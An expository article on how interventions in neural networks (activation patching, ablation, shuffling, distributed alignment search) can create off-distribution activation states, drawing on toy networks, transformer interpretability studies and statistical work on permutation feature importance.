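# Off-distribution artefacts when interventions break correlations between neural network activations

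## Activations, patching and the question of what a network relies on

A neural network computes its output from an input through intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. They often do this by intervention, which means overwriting some activations while the network runs and recording how the output changes. An off-distribution artefact is a change in the output that occurs because the overwriting created a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces. The problem is worst when the researcher wants to know whether the network uses a relation between activations, such as the distance between two of them. Most of the relevant experiments use transformer language models.

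### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Each position in the sequence has its own vector of numbers, which starts as a code for the token plus a code for the position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of its starting value and the outputs of the layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research in this area, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position.

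A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 Small), which are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the key's position when it copies information. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768 before adding it to the residual stream.

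After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers usually measure an intervention's effect by the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. This equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so a logit difference of 3.5 means the first is about 33 times as probable as the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than any other, partly because it ignores anything that raises both logits equally. They also warn that if the model initially gives the wrong answer a higher logit, an intervention that merely damages the model, and so flattens its predictions, will shift the logit difference towards the right answer and can look like a success.

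### Patching, ablation and shuffling

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to find the components that supply the location. Activation patching, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), uses two runs. In the source run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activation of one component, such as the output of a middle MLP layer. In the base run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", but the researcher replaces that component's activation with the stored one and lets the model compute everything downstream as usual. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

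In practice, the output of a patched run typically lies somewhere between those of the two ordinary runs, and the researcher measures how far the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" has moved. The choice of source also determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the components that handle the language of the prompt, and may miss those that recall the fact.

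Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution to see what fails. In the Colosseum example, the researcher would not need the Eiffel Tower input. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input chosen at random. Zero is an arbitrary choice, because later components may depend on the average value as a constant offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead.

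Shuffling applies the same idea to a whole set of examples. The researcher runs the model on, say, a hundred landmark sentences, records the component's activation on each, and randomly reassigns the hundred values to the sentences. The model computed every one of these values, and the set as a whole is unchanged, but the values are no longer paired with their original sentences. The model may now process the Colosseum sentence with one component in its Colosseum state and another in its Louvre state. This removes any correlation between the two components across the hundred sentences. If performance drops, something about the pairing mattered, but it is harder to tell what.

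### Patching part of a vector

A component's activation is usually a vector that carries several kinds of information at once, and replacing all of it is a blunt test. Subspace patching replaces only the part that lies along chosen directions:

new state = base state + P Pᵀ (source state − base state)

The columns of P are the chosen directions, which are at right angles to each other and have length one. Multiplying a vector by P Pᵀ keeps the part that lies along them and discards the rest. The formula takes the difference between source and base, keeps its component in the chosen subspace, and adds that to the base. For example, if a two-number activation has base state (3, 1) and source state (5, 4), and P is the single direction (1, 0), then the difference is (2, 3), its part along P is (2, 0), and the new state is (5, 1). If the columns of P span the whole space, the new state is the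 source state, and the method becomes whole-state patching.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses P by gradient descent. The researcher starts from a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm with named variables. For any pair of inputs, this algorithm predicts what the network should output if one variable took its value from the source while everything else stayed as in the base. DAS rotates the activation vectors into a new coordinate system, copies a few coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Over many pairs, it adjusts the rotation to bring the outputs closer to the predictions. The network's weights stay frozen, and the copied coordinate axes are the columns of P. Geiger and colleagues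 score the result by the share of pairs on which the output matches the prediction.

A toy network from the same work shows why the rotation is needed. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, and answers "true" if these add up to more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) exceeds this threshold, so the network computes a logical "and". The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input (1, 1). Patching only the first hidden value from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If that hidden value represented the first input, the answer should have changed to "true". Undoing the rotation before patching gives coordinates that match the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate then changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), which gives hidden values of (0.60, 1.28)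 and the answer "true".

DAS selects a direction by its effect on the output, so a good score mainly shows that intervening on some direction changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights. It found nothing when the hidden layers were small. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the score rose above chance, even though the network could not do the task.

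### Mary, John and the milk

Many of the experiments on patching and ablation share one task, indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues devised for GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John got home, John gave the milk to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random places, objects and single-token names. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases.

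*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. Wang and colleagues' figure is much higher because they compare only the two names with each other.

Wang and colleagues used patching and ablation to trace the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before. A second group, the S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John), sends the last position in the sentence a signal that steers attention away from the repeated name. The name mover heads in the last few layers then put most of their attention on the remaining name and copy it to the output. Makelov and colleagues describe the dominant part of the S-inhibition signal as information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.

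That makes order convenient to patch, since a researcher can swap "Mary and John" for "John and Mary" without changing the rest of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on such pairs. They optimised the patched direction to maximise the logit difference when source and base had the names in the same order, and to minimise it when the order differed. A successful patch makes the model behave as if the names were in the source's order, and so pushes it towards "John".

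### Relations between activations

Patching one component can show that its value matters, but whether the network also uses the relation between that value and another is a separate question. Philosophers of representation have studied this question too. According to structural correspondence accounts, a set of internal states can represent something in the way a map does, because relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites a finding by Abdou and colleagues that the similarities between language model activations for words like "violet" and "turquoise" modestly match the similarities between the colours. He thinks that this alone shows little, because correspondences are so common that some will be coincidental, and the network has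 to exploit a correspondence before it can count as a representation.

Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 book analyses what such exploitation involves, Williams distinguishes two questions. One, which he calls the causal sensitivity question, is whether later processing depends on the relation between the internal states. His illustration comes from Shea's earlier paper, *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). Suppose the neurons in a brain differ slightly in colour, and their relative hues happen to mirror some relation among objects in the person's surroundings. The hues still represent nothing, in part because no process in the brain uses the difference in colour between two neurons as input. Shea's example of a real map is the place cells of rats, neurons that respond to particular locations. As Camp explains in *Organization and Structure in the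 Service of Systematicity*, a discussion of Shea's book, the relevant relation is how the cells fire together, which varies with the distance and direction between the places. The cells' positions in the brain do not mirror the places.

Williams notes that the best-known patching work leaves open whether networks are sensitive to relations between activations. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced the downstream effects of interventions on particular activations, which did not test this. For example, one network might add a score from activation A to a score from activation B, while another checks whether A and B are equal. Changing A alone can change the output of both networks, but only the second depends on the relation between A and B. Single patches can also miss a dependence entirely. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that switches on only if A and B are both on. If both start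 off, turning on either one alone does nothing, so a researcher who patched them one at a time in this direction would conclude that neither mattered.

Some parts of a transformer could respond to relations between vectors. An attention head compares queries with keys, and Williams suggests that an MLP layer might compute the offset between two vectors once attention has brought them together. He cites an experiment on vector addition by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as a hint of the sort of evidence needed. He thinks the question has to be settled separately for each relation, because a model may be sensitive to one kind of vector arithmetic but not to distance in general.

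His other question, success relevance, is whether the correspondence with something outside the system explains why it does well at its tasks. Williams imagines a frog in whose brain the distances between activation states match, by chance, the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances between its activation states, but their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that requiring a tie to success is too strict, because someone who reads a good map upside down will fail as reliably as someone else succeeds. He requires robust behaviour instead. The dispute matters little for patching experiments, because they provide evidence mainly about causal sensitivity, and a relation to which processing is not sensitive cannot explain success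 or failure.

The obvious way to test whether a network is sensitive to a relation, such as the distance between two activations, is to move one activation, hold the other still and watch the output. In ordinary runs the two do not move independently, because both depend on the same input. The toy network with two hidden values has four possible inputs and therefore four natural states, meaning the joint activation values that occur without intervention: (0, 0), (0.94, 0.34), (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Patching the first value alone produced (0.60, 0.94). Each number occurs in a natural run, but the pair never does, so the state is off-distribution. Adding the two numbers shows why this network answered "false", but nobody can do the same for a language model with hundreds of numbers at every position. To find out whether such a model uses a relation, a researcher has to break it, which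 can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally.

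## Why a drop after shuffling has two explanations

When accuracy falls after shuffling, the network may have been using the relation that the shuffle broke, or it may just handle off-distribution combinations badly, for reasons that don't affect how it works on normal inputs. Two made-up networks, small enough to work out by hand, show the same fall, one for each reason.

### Two networks with the same score

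Both networks compute two activations, a and b, from the input. Each activation is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half.

In network A, the two activations match on 80% of inputs, and the task is to report whether they match. The network compares them and is always right.

In network B, the two activations, a and b, match on every natural input, and the task is to report a. The network reads off a, but it also contains a unit that flips the answer if a and b differ. This unit never fires on natural inputs, so the network is also always right on them. The unit is a simple hidden pathway, a route through the network that natural inputs leave inactive and an intervention can activate.

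Now suppose a researcher shuffles b across the inputs, so that it is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the value of a. Network A still compares the two values correctly, but b now comes from some other input, so the network gives the right answer only half the time. In network B, the two activations now differ on half of the inputs, and on those the unit fires and turns a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in both networks.

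A less disruptive test replaces b only with values that occur naturally with the given a. In network A, the new b matches a on 80% of inputs, whether or not the old one did. The answer is right if the old and new pairs both match or if neither does, so accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In network B, each value of a occurs with only one value of b, so the replacement changes nothing.

| Accuracy | Network A | Network B |
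|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 100% | 100% |
| b shuffled across all inputs | 50% | 50% |
| b drawn from values that occur with the given a | 68% | 100% |

In network A, all four combinations of a and b occur naturally, so shuffling only changes how often each one occurs. In network B, shuffling creates two combinations that never occur naturally, and all of the errors come from those two.

The fall to 68% shows that b affects network A's output within its natural states. It doesn't show that the output depends on whether a and b match, because a network with the same activations that reported only b would also fall to 68%. To show that the match matters, the researcher has to find an interaction effect, where the effect of b depends on a. In network A, changing b from +1 to −1 changes the output from "match" to "differ" when a is +1, and from "differ" to "match" when a is −1.

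### Whether network B is sensitive to the relation

Under intervention, network B's output depends on whether a and b match, because that determines whether the unit fires. This dependence is absent in natural operation, where deleting the unit would not change the network's answer to any ordinary input.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) name the two senses in *Null importance*. A variable is functionally irrelevant if the prediction function does not depend on it anywhere, including at combinations of values that never occur in the data. It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. In network B, the activation b is functionally relevant but conditionally irrelevant.

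Which sense matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. The unit doesn't help explain why network B does well at its task, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the network will do if something, such as an unusual input, makes a and b stop varying together. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, make a similar point about two input variables whose effects nearly cancel because they are correlated. Scoring both close to zero would mislead anyone who might later control them separately.

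Outputs alone cannot distinguish network B from a network that simply copies b and compares nothing. Network B flips a whenever b differs from it, and because each activation has only two possible values, the result always equals b. Both networks therefore produce the same output in all four states, and they differ only internally, in the unit that responds to a mismatch. For the same reason, shuffling a instead of b would leave network B at 100%, while network A would again fall to 50%. Shuffling a separates networks A and B here because the flaw happens to cancel exactly, and there is no reason to expect this to work for activations with many possible values.

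### Relations that never vary

The gentler test becomes less sensitive as the inputs to network A become more uniform, even if the network itself stays the same. Suppose a and b match on a share p of inputs. After a natural replacement of b, the accuracy is p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8, 90.5% when p is 0.95 and about 98% when p is 0.99. When p reaches 1, the accuracy is 100%, so the test detects nothing, although the network still compares a with b on every input. Unrestricted shuffling gives 50% accuracy for every value of p.

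At p = 1, network A answers "match" to every input, as would a network that ignored both activations and could only answer "match". In general, if b always equals a, then in every natural state any output f(a, b) equals f(a, a), which depends on a alone. A test that stays within natural states therefore cannot reveal whether the network relies on a relation that never varies, no matter how many inputs are sampled.

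Raskutti and colleagues give a similar example with two input variables that are exact copies of each other. One model predicts the outcome from the second variable alone, and another averages the two. The models' predictions agree on all possible data, but only the averaging model depends on the first variable. Raskutti and colleagues also prove when the two kinds of relevance must coincide. The proof assumes some smoothness, that the variables fully determine the outcome, and that the variable in question still varies over its range once the others are fixed. The activation b in network B fails the last condition.

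To go further, a researcher has to either use states that don't occur naturally, and accept the risk of artefacts, or examine the mechanism directly. In network B, inspecting the weights would reveal the unit. A relation that varies very rarely is nearly as hard to test as one that never varies, because a sample of ordinary inputs may contain no exceptions.

### Shuffled input features

Statisticians ran into the problem with a model's inputs, which they call features. Permutation feature importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees), shuffles one feature across the examples and records how much the model's error grows. Resample ablation does the same to a component of a language model. If the features depend on each other, shuffling produces impossible examples. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted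 Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions records of retired children and of people who finished high school before they were born.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, which they first circulated in 2019, showed what this does to the scores. They simulated data in which the true effect of every feature is known:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

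Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation the researchers can set. They trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on the data. Since x₁ to x₅ have the same coefficient, they should come out as equally important.

Hooker and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, a feature's expected score is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, and does not depend on the correlation between features. The variance of these features is 1/12, so the score is about 0.167 for each of the first five and 0.375 for x₁₀. In the more flexible models, shuffling ranked x₁ and x₂ higher when they were highly correlated, although their effect on y had not changed.

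Hooker and colleagues explained this with a simpler case in which y depends only on x₁, but x₂ is correlated with x₁. When x₁ is plotted against x₂, the training examples lie close to a diagonal line. Shuffling x₂ moves some of them into the empty corners, where one variable is high and the other is low. There, a random forest can only average training examples from near the diagonal, and which ones it averages depends partly on x₂. Its prediction therefore changes with x₂, which makes x₂ look important even though it has no effect on y.

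Neural networks go wrong in a less regular way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks, with 20 hidden units each, on data of this kind and found that their predictions differed from one another much more in the corners than along the diagonal. An importance score that depends on the corners therefore partly reflects which network training happened to produce. Of the statistical work, this is probably the closest to the worry about activations, since the training data doesn't constrain what a network does with combinations it never received.

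The effect also appeared in real data. Hooker and colleagues used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it without retraining the forest, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, presumably because other features carried much of the same information.

### Models that resemble the two networks

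Networks A and B both resemble published examples of models with ordinary input features. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that matches network A except that its two yes-or-no features are independent. The model correctly predicts whether the features differ. Neither feature alone helps predict the answer, yet shuffling either one makes half of the predictions wrong.

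Their counterpart to network B is a model that predicts y as x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and y is an unrelated random number with variance 1. On real data the model always predicts zero, so its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ makes the prediction the difference between two unrelated numbers and raises the error to 3. This gives x₁ a score of 2, although it has nothing to do with y.

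Training can produce a similar model. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interaction terms on 7,000 simulated examples in which x₂ was x₁ plus a tiny amount of noise and neither affected the outcome. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in new data, but it also contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is close to zero when the two features agree. Shuffling either feature meant the two parts no longer cancelled, so permutation importance identified both features as relevant. A researcher who took this result at face value would conclude that the model relies on the difference between x₁ and x₂, but that difference has almost no influence on predictions for real data.

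### Testing for extrapolation

One response is to keep the ordinary shuffle but check whether it has produced unrealistic examples. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) does this for random forests. Each tree in a forest sorts an example into a group of training examples, called a leaf, and bases its prediction on that group. *TRIP* measures how far a shuffled example lies, on average, from the training examples in its leaves. A large distance means the forest is extrapolating.

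Even a harmless shuffle produces some distance, so they need a standard of comparison. Before training, they add a feature of random noise that is independent of everything else. They then test whether shuffling a real feature produces larger distances than shuffling the noise feature, and obtain a p-value for each real feature.

In simulations with eight features and 500 examples, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for the independent features was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent. In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, but they ranked first when Foote and Krizanc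 shuffled conditionally on the other features. Weak dependence was harder to detect. For a group with correlations of only 0.25, about half of the p-values fell between roughly 0.3 and 0.7.

In the toy networks, this kind of check would flag the half of network B's shuffled states that resemble nothing in the data, and none of network A's. Applying it to real networks is harder for two reasons. The distance measure relies on leaves, which a neural network does not have, so someone would have to find a substitute. The test also works less well with many dimensions. In simulations with 50 to 150 examples, Foote and Krizanc raised the number of features from 10 to 250, and the test gradually lost the ability to tell dependent features from independent ones. Larger samples helped only slightly. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, although a researcher can record far more than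 150 examples of it. Foote and Krizanc recommend first compressing the features into a few summary components, but the scores then describe those components rather than the original features.

A positive result also doesn't show what caused the drop. A network may use a relation in its natural states and also behave abnormally in the unnatural states a shuffle produces, and the test would still flag the shuffle.

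### Conditional and restricted permutation

The other response is to change the shuffle so that it produces only plausible examples, as in the gentler test of networks A and B. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed this after finding that the trees in a random forest select correlated features more often during training, and that the ordinary shuffle then gives those features a further advantage.

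Their method divides the examples into groups that are similar in the other features and shuffles only within each group. Debeer and Strobl (2020) explain in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* that the groups come from split points the trees have already learned. The method considers only the features whose statistical association with the shuffled one passes a threshold, because using all of them would make the groups so small that shuffling would hardly change anything.

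Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle differently. They predict a feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors among the examples, and add them back to the predictions. A shuffled value then stays close to the value predicted from the other features. This alone can still produce values outside the feature's possible range, so they first convert every feature to a bell-curve scale and convert the result back at the end. They prove that the new examples follow the original distribution exactly if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they follow a multivariate normal distribution on the converted scale. A second version generates the replacements with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the dependence among the real ones.

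They tried both on the simulation by Hooker and colleagues, with 2,000 examples and 50 repetitions. When x₁ and x₂ are independent, the correct score for each is 0.1667. At a correlation of 0.9, the score they treat as the ground truth drops to 0.0332, because x₁ can vary little once x₂ is known. The restricted shuffles gave scores close to this value for the linear model and the neural network, and more variable scores for the random forest. With the ordinary shuffle, the scores for the linear model and the neural network stayed near 0.1667, and only the forest's scores went above it.

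The choice of ground truth in these results favours the restricted methods. The coefficient of x₁ is the same at every correlation, and a linear model that has learned it correctly predicts well even in the empty corners. For such a model, 0.1667 correctly measures how strongly the prediction depends on x₁ when x₁ moves freely. The forest's inflated scores are wrong both by this measure and by the chosen ground truth.

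Borgonovo and colleagues' results for house prices in Boston are harder to dispute. They fitted a linear regression with interaction terms, and the ordinary shuffle gave the feature ZN a score of about 220. A model that ignored all the features and predicted the average price for every house would have a mean squared error of 84.3, the variance of the prices. Shuffling one of the 13 features therefore made the predictions far worse than ignoring all 13 would have, which only makes sense if the model was making wild predictions for unrealistic houses. Under the first restricted method, ZN's score fell to 0.72, and the score of another feature, CRIM, fell from about 95 to 0.65.

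The problem affected a neural network trained on the same data much more than the random forest. The network's ordinary score for one feature was about 300% higher than its restricted score. The two restricted methods also disagreed, since the knockoff version still gave ZN a score of 54. The knockoffs may have failed to remove some extrapolation, but either way, methods called "restricted" differ in how restrictive they are.

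### The objection that this answers a different question

One objection to conditional shuffling is that it measures something different from ordinary shuffling, rather than measuring the same thing more accurately. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that changing the shuffle also changes the interpretation of the result. For example, if two features are identical, each is fully predictable from the other, so conditional shuffling leaves both unchanged and gives both a score of zero, however heavily the model uses them.

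Debeer and Strobl accept this and treat the two scores as answers to different questions. In their example, a company has developed two screening tests for a disease, Test A and Test B, and can afford to use only one. If the company will use the chosen test alone, it should ask how well each one predicts the disease by itself. If the chosen test will supplement an established Test X, the company should ask how much each one adds to Test X, and a test that duplicates Test X adds nothing.

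Zhu and Apley consider underestimating importance to be as serious a problem as extrapolation. They suggest that Hooker and colleagues may have recommended conditional shuffling because they worried more about extrapolation. The network that copies b and ignores a supports Zhu and Apley's view. If a and b always match, replacing b conditionally on a leaves the accuracy at 100%, even though b is the only activation the network uses.

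The objection is right that a score of zero after a conditional shuffle does not mean that the network ignores the activation, but it does not apply to nonzero scores. Ewald and colleagues show that, whatever the model, a nonzero conditional score always means that the feature carries information about the outcome beyond what the other features contain. A score of zero means that the feature carries no such information only if the model is optimal in a specific sense. For someone who suspects an artefact, a nonzero score is the useful result. Network A's fall to 68% cannot come from a unit like the one in network B, because every state in the test was a natural one.

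Zhu and Apley propose a compromise between the two kinds of shuffle. They change a variable by small steps near real examples, record how the prediction responds, and add up the responses along paths through the data. In their simulations, this gave reliable rankings even for strongly correlated variables, and a redundant copy can still receive credit. The method requires variables with meaningful intermediate values, which the activations in the toy networks lack. If two activations are always equal, even a small change to one creates a state that never occurs naturally, though it is closer to the natural states than a shuffled one would be. A model that responds abruptly to mismatches could therefore still produce an artefact.

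Another difficulty with conditional shuffling of activations is choosing what to condition on. If 767 of the 768 numbers in a residual stream are enough to identify the input, they also determine the last one, so a shuffle that conditions on all of them changes nothing. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) offers a compromise by letting the researcher choose which variables keep their relation to the shuffled one. A researcher interested in a and b could condition on a alone when shuffling b, which keeps every pair of a and b natural. But the new value of b may be inconsistent with a third activation, which would still put the network in an off-distribution state.

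## The mathematics of partly replaced states

Shuffling an activation, or patching it from another input, leaves the network in a state assembled from two runs. Whether this mixed state could occur naturally depends on the shape of the set of natural states, and its effect on the output depends on the computation that follows.

### Mixtures of natural states

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and its natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Copying the second number from (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre. This state is outside the disc, although each of its numbers occurs in natural states. Grant, Han and colleagues use this example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) to show that ordinary patching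 can produce off-distribution states.

If every part of the disc is equally likely, the two numbers have a correlation of zero. They still depend on each other, because a large value of one rules out a large value of the other. Checking only that two activations are uncorrelated therefore does not show that it is safe to mix them.

The factor √2 is the worst case. If the natural states fill a disc evenly, only about 9.5% of random mixtures land outside it. If they evenly fill a ball with 768 dimensions and each mixture takes half of its coordinates from each state, nearly half of the mixtures land outside, but typically by only one or two per cent of the radius. The geometry shows that patching can produce states outside the natural set, but how far outside they land in a real network has to be measured.

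Grant and colleagues also prove for which sets mixing two natural states always gives another natural state. In such a set, if the first number is x in one natural state and the second number is y in another, mixing the two states gives (x, y), so every combination of possible values must be natural. If the set is also convex, meaning that it has no dents or gaps, the possible values of each number form an interval. The set is then a rectangle with its sides parallel to the axes or, in more dimensions, a box.

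Sets with gaps can qualify if they form a grid. Network A's four states do, since they include every combination of +1 and −1, but Network B's two natural states, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), do not. In the toy network that Geiger and colleagues used to explain DAS, the four natural states are the corners of a square tilted by 20 degrees. Patching one hidden value produces a state that isn't a corner. Undoing the rotation first aligns the square with the axes, so every patch lands on a corner. No rotation can do this for a disc, because rotating a disc doesn't change its shape relative to the axes.

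The same argument applies when the two numbers belong to different components or different positions in the text. Patching one component keeps the network within its natural states only if every value of that component can occur with every state of the rest of the network.

### Measurements in language models

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models. One method, mean-difference patching, takes the average activation in one condition, subtracts the average in another, and adds the resulting fixed vector to an activation. They repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the patched activations with natural ones from text in which the attributes were swapped between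 entities.

They also tested sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation from a combination of a few learned features. The reconstruction is imperfect, so putting it back into the model changes the activation. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same Llama model with 2,000 natural activations. They also tested Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many coordinates to copy. For this method, they compared 1,000 patched activations with 1,000 natural ones in the setting of the original Boundless DAS study, which used the Alpaca model.

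Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. Two samples of natural activations also differ by chance, so they subtracted the distance between two such samples. They repeated the comparison with other measures, including the distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one and an estimate of how densely natural activations surround it.

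All three methods produced divergence, though its size is shown only in charts, without numerical values. The result for mean-difference patching is an average over all layers. The plot of individual activations uses layer 10, where the distance was smallest, so the separation it shows does not come from picking the worst layer.

Only Boundless DAS mixes coordinates from two states as in the disc example. Mean-difference patching adds a vector, and an autoencoder makes reconstruction errors, so the box theorem does not explain the divergence these two methods produce. A large distance also does not necessarily make an experiment misleading. The distance includes movement in directions that later layers ignore, while even a short step can change the output if it crosses a threshold. Grant and colleagues accept this and say their measurements do not by themselves invalidate the methods or the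 earlier studies.

### Changes that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless if it doesn't change the computation of interest. The simplest case is a change in the null space of the next weight matrix W, the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a v to an activation h doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. In a talk on the work, Grant and colleagues gave an example in which the rows of W are (1, −1) and (2, −2), and v is (1, 1). The activations (3, 1) and (4, 2) then both produce (2, 4).

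The definition extends to all the computation after the patch. Let ψ(h) be the output that the rest of the network computes from h. A change v is harmless to behaviour if ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every state h that matters. Such changes need not lie in the null space of a single matrix. For example, a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so subtracting 2 from an input of −1 does not affect its output, but subtracting 2 from an input of +1 does. Whether a change is harmless can therefore depend on the state to which a researcher applies it, and no finite set of test inputs covers every state.

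Grant and colleagues also describe a case where breaking a correlation is harmless. Suppose a and b are positively correlated, but the network uses only the sign of b. One input gives (a, b) = (5, 3) and another gives (1, 1). Patching b from the second into the first gives (5, 1), which may never occur naturally. The output stays the same because b is still positive, and the researcher rightly concludes that the exact size of b does not matter here.

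### Hidden pathways and dormant changes

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, or if it leaves a change that shows only in some contexts. They constructed a small network in which mean-difference patching does the former. It takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

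The network outputs "class A" if the units' activations add up to more than zero, and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average class A state minus the average class B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this vector to both class B states.

| State | h₁ to h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, state 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, state 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
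| Class B, state 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, state 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, state 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, state 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "class A", so we can't tell from the answers alone that they work differently. In state 2, the patch works through u₁, which the network also uses for natural class A inputs, but in state 1 it works entirely through u₃, which is inactive on all natural inputs.

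As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class A states. The effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that it came from the hidden pathway. The result supports only a weaker conclusion, because both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero. The check therefore also removes the effect in state 2, which never involved u₃. The midpoint is not a natural state either, and this network does not assign it to class A.

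To show a dormant change, Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context value. Class C's score is u₃ plus the context value minus 1. Class B's score is always 0.25, and class A's is u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃. After the patch to class B's state 1, classes A and B tie at 0.25, which they count as a win for A. With a context value of 0, class C scores −0.5 and the patch looks like a success. With a context value of 1, class C scores 0.5 and wins, even though it scores 0 and loses for every natural state in that context. A researcher who tested only a context value of 0 would miss the change.

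Another of their examples is closer to the question of relations. A network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. The base state is (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source state is (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Patching only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = −1. The decision changes to that of the source, just as it would if h₂ carried the relevant information. Patching h₃ and h₄, which do carry it, also gives y = −1.

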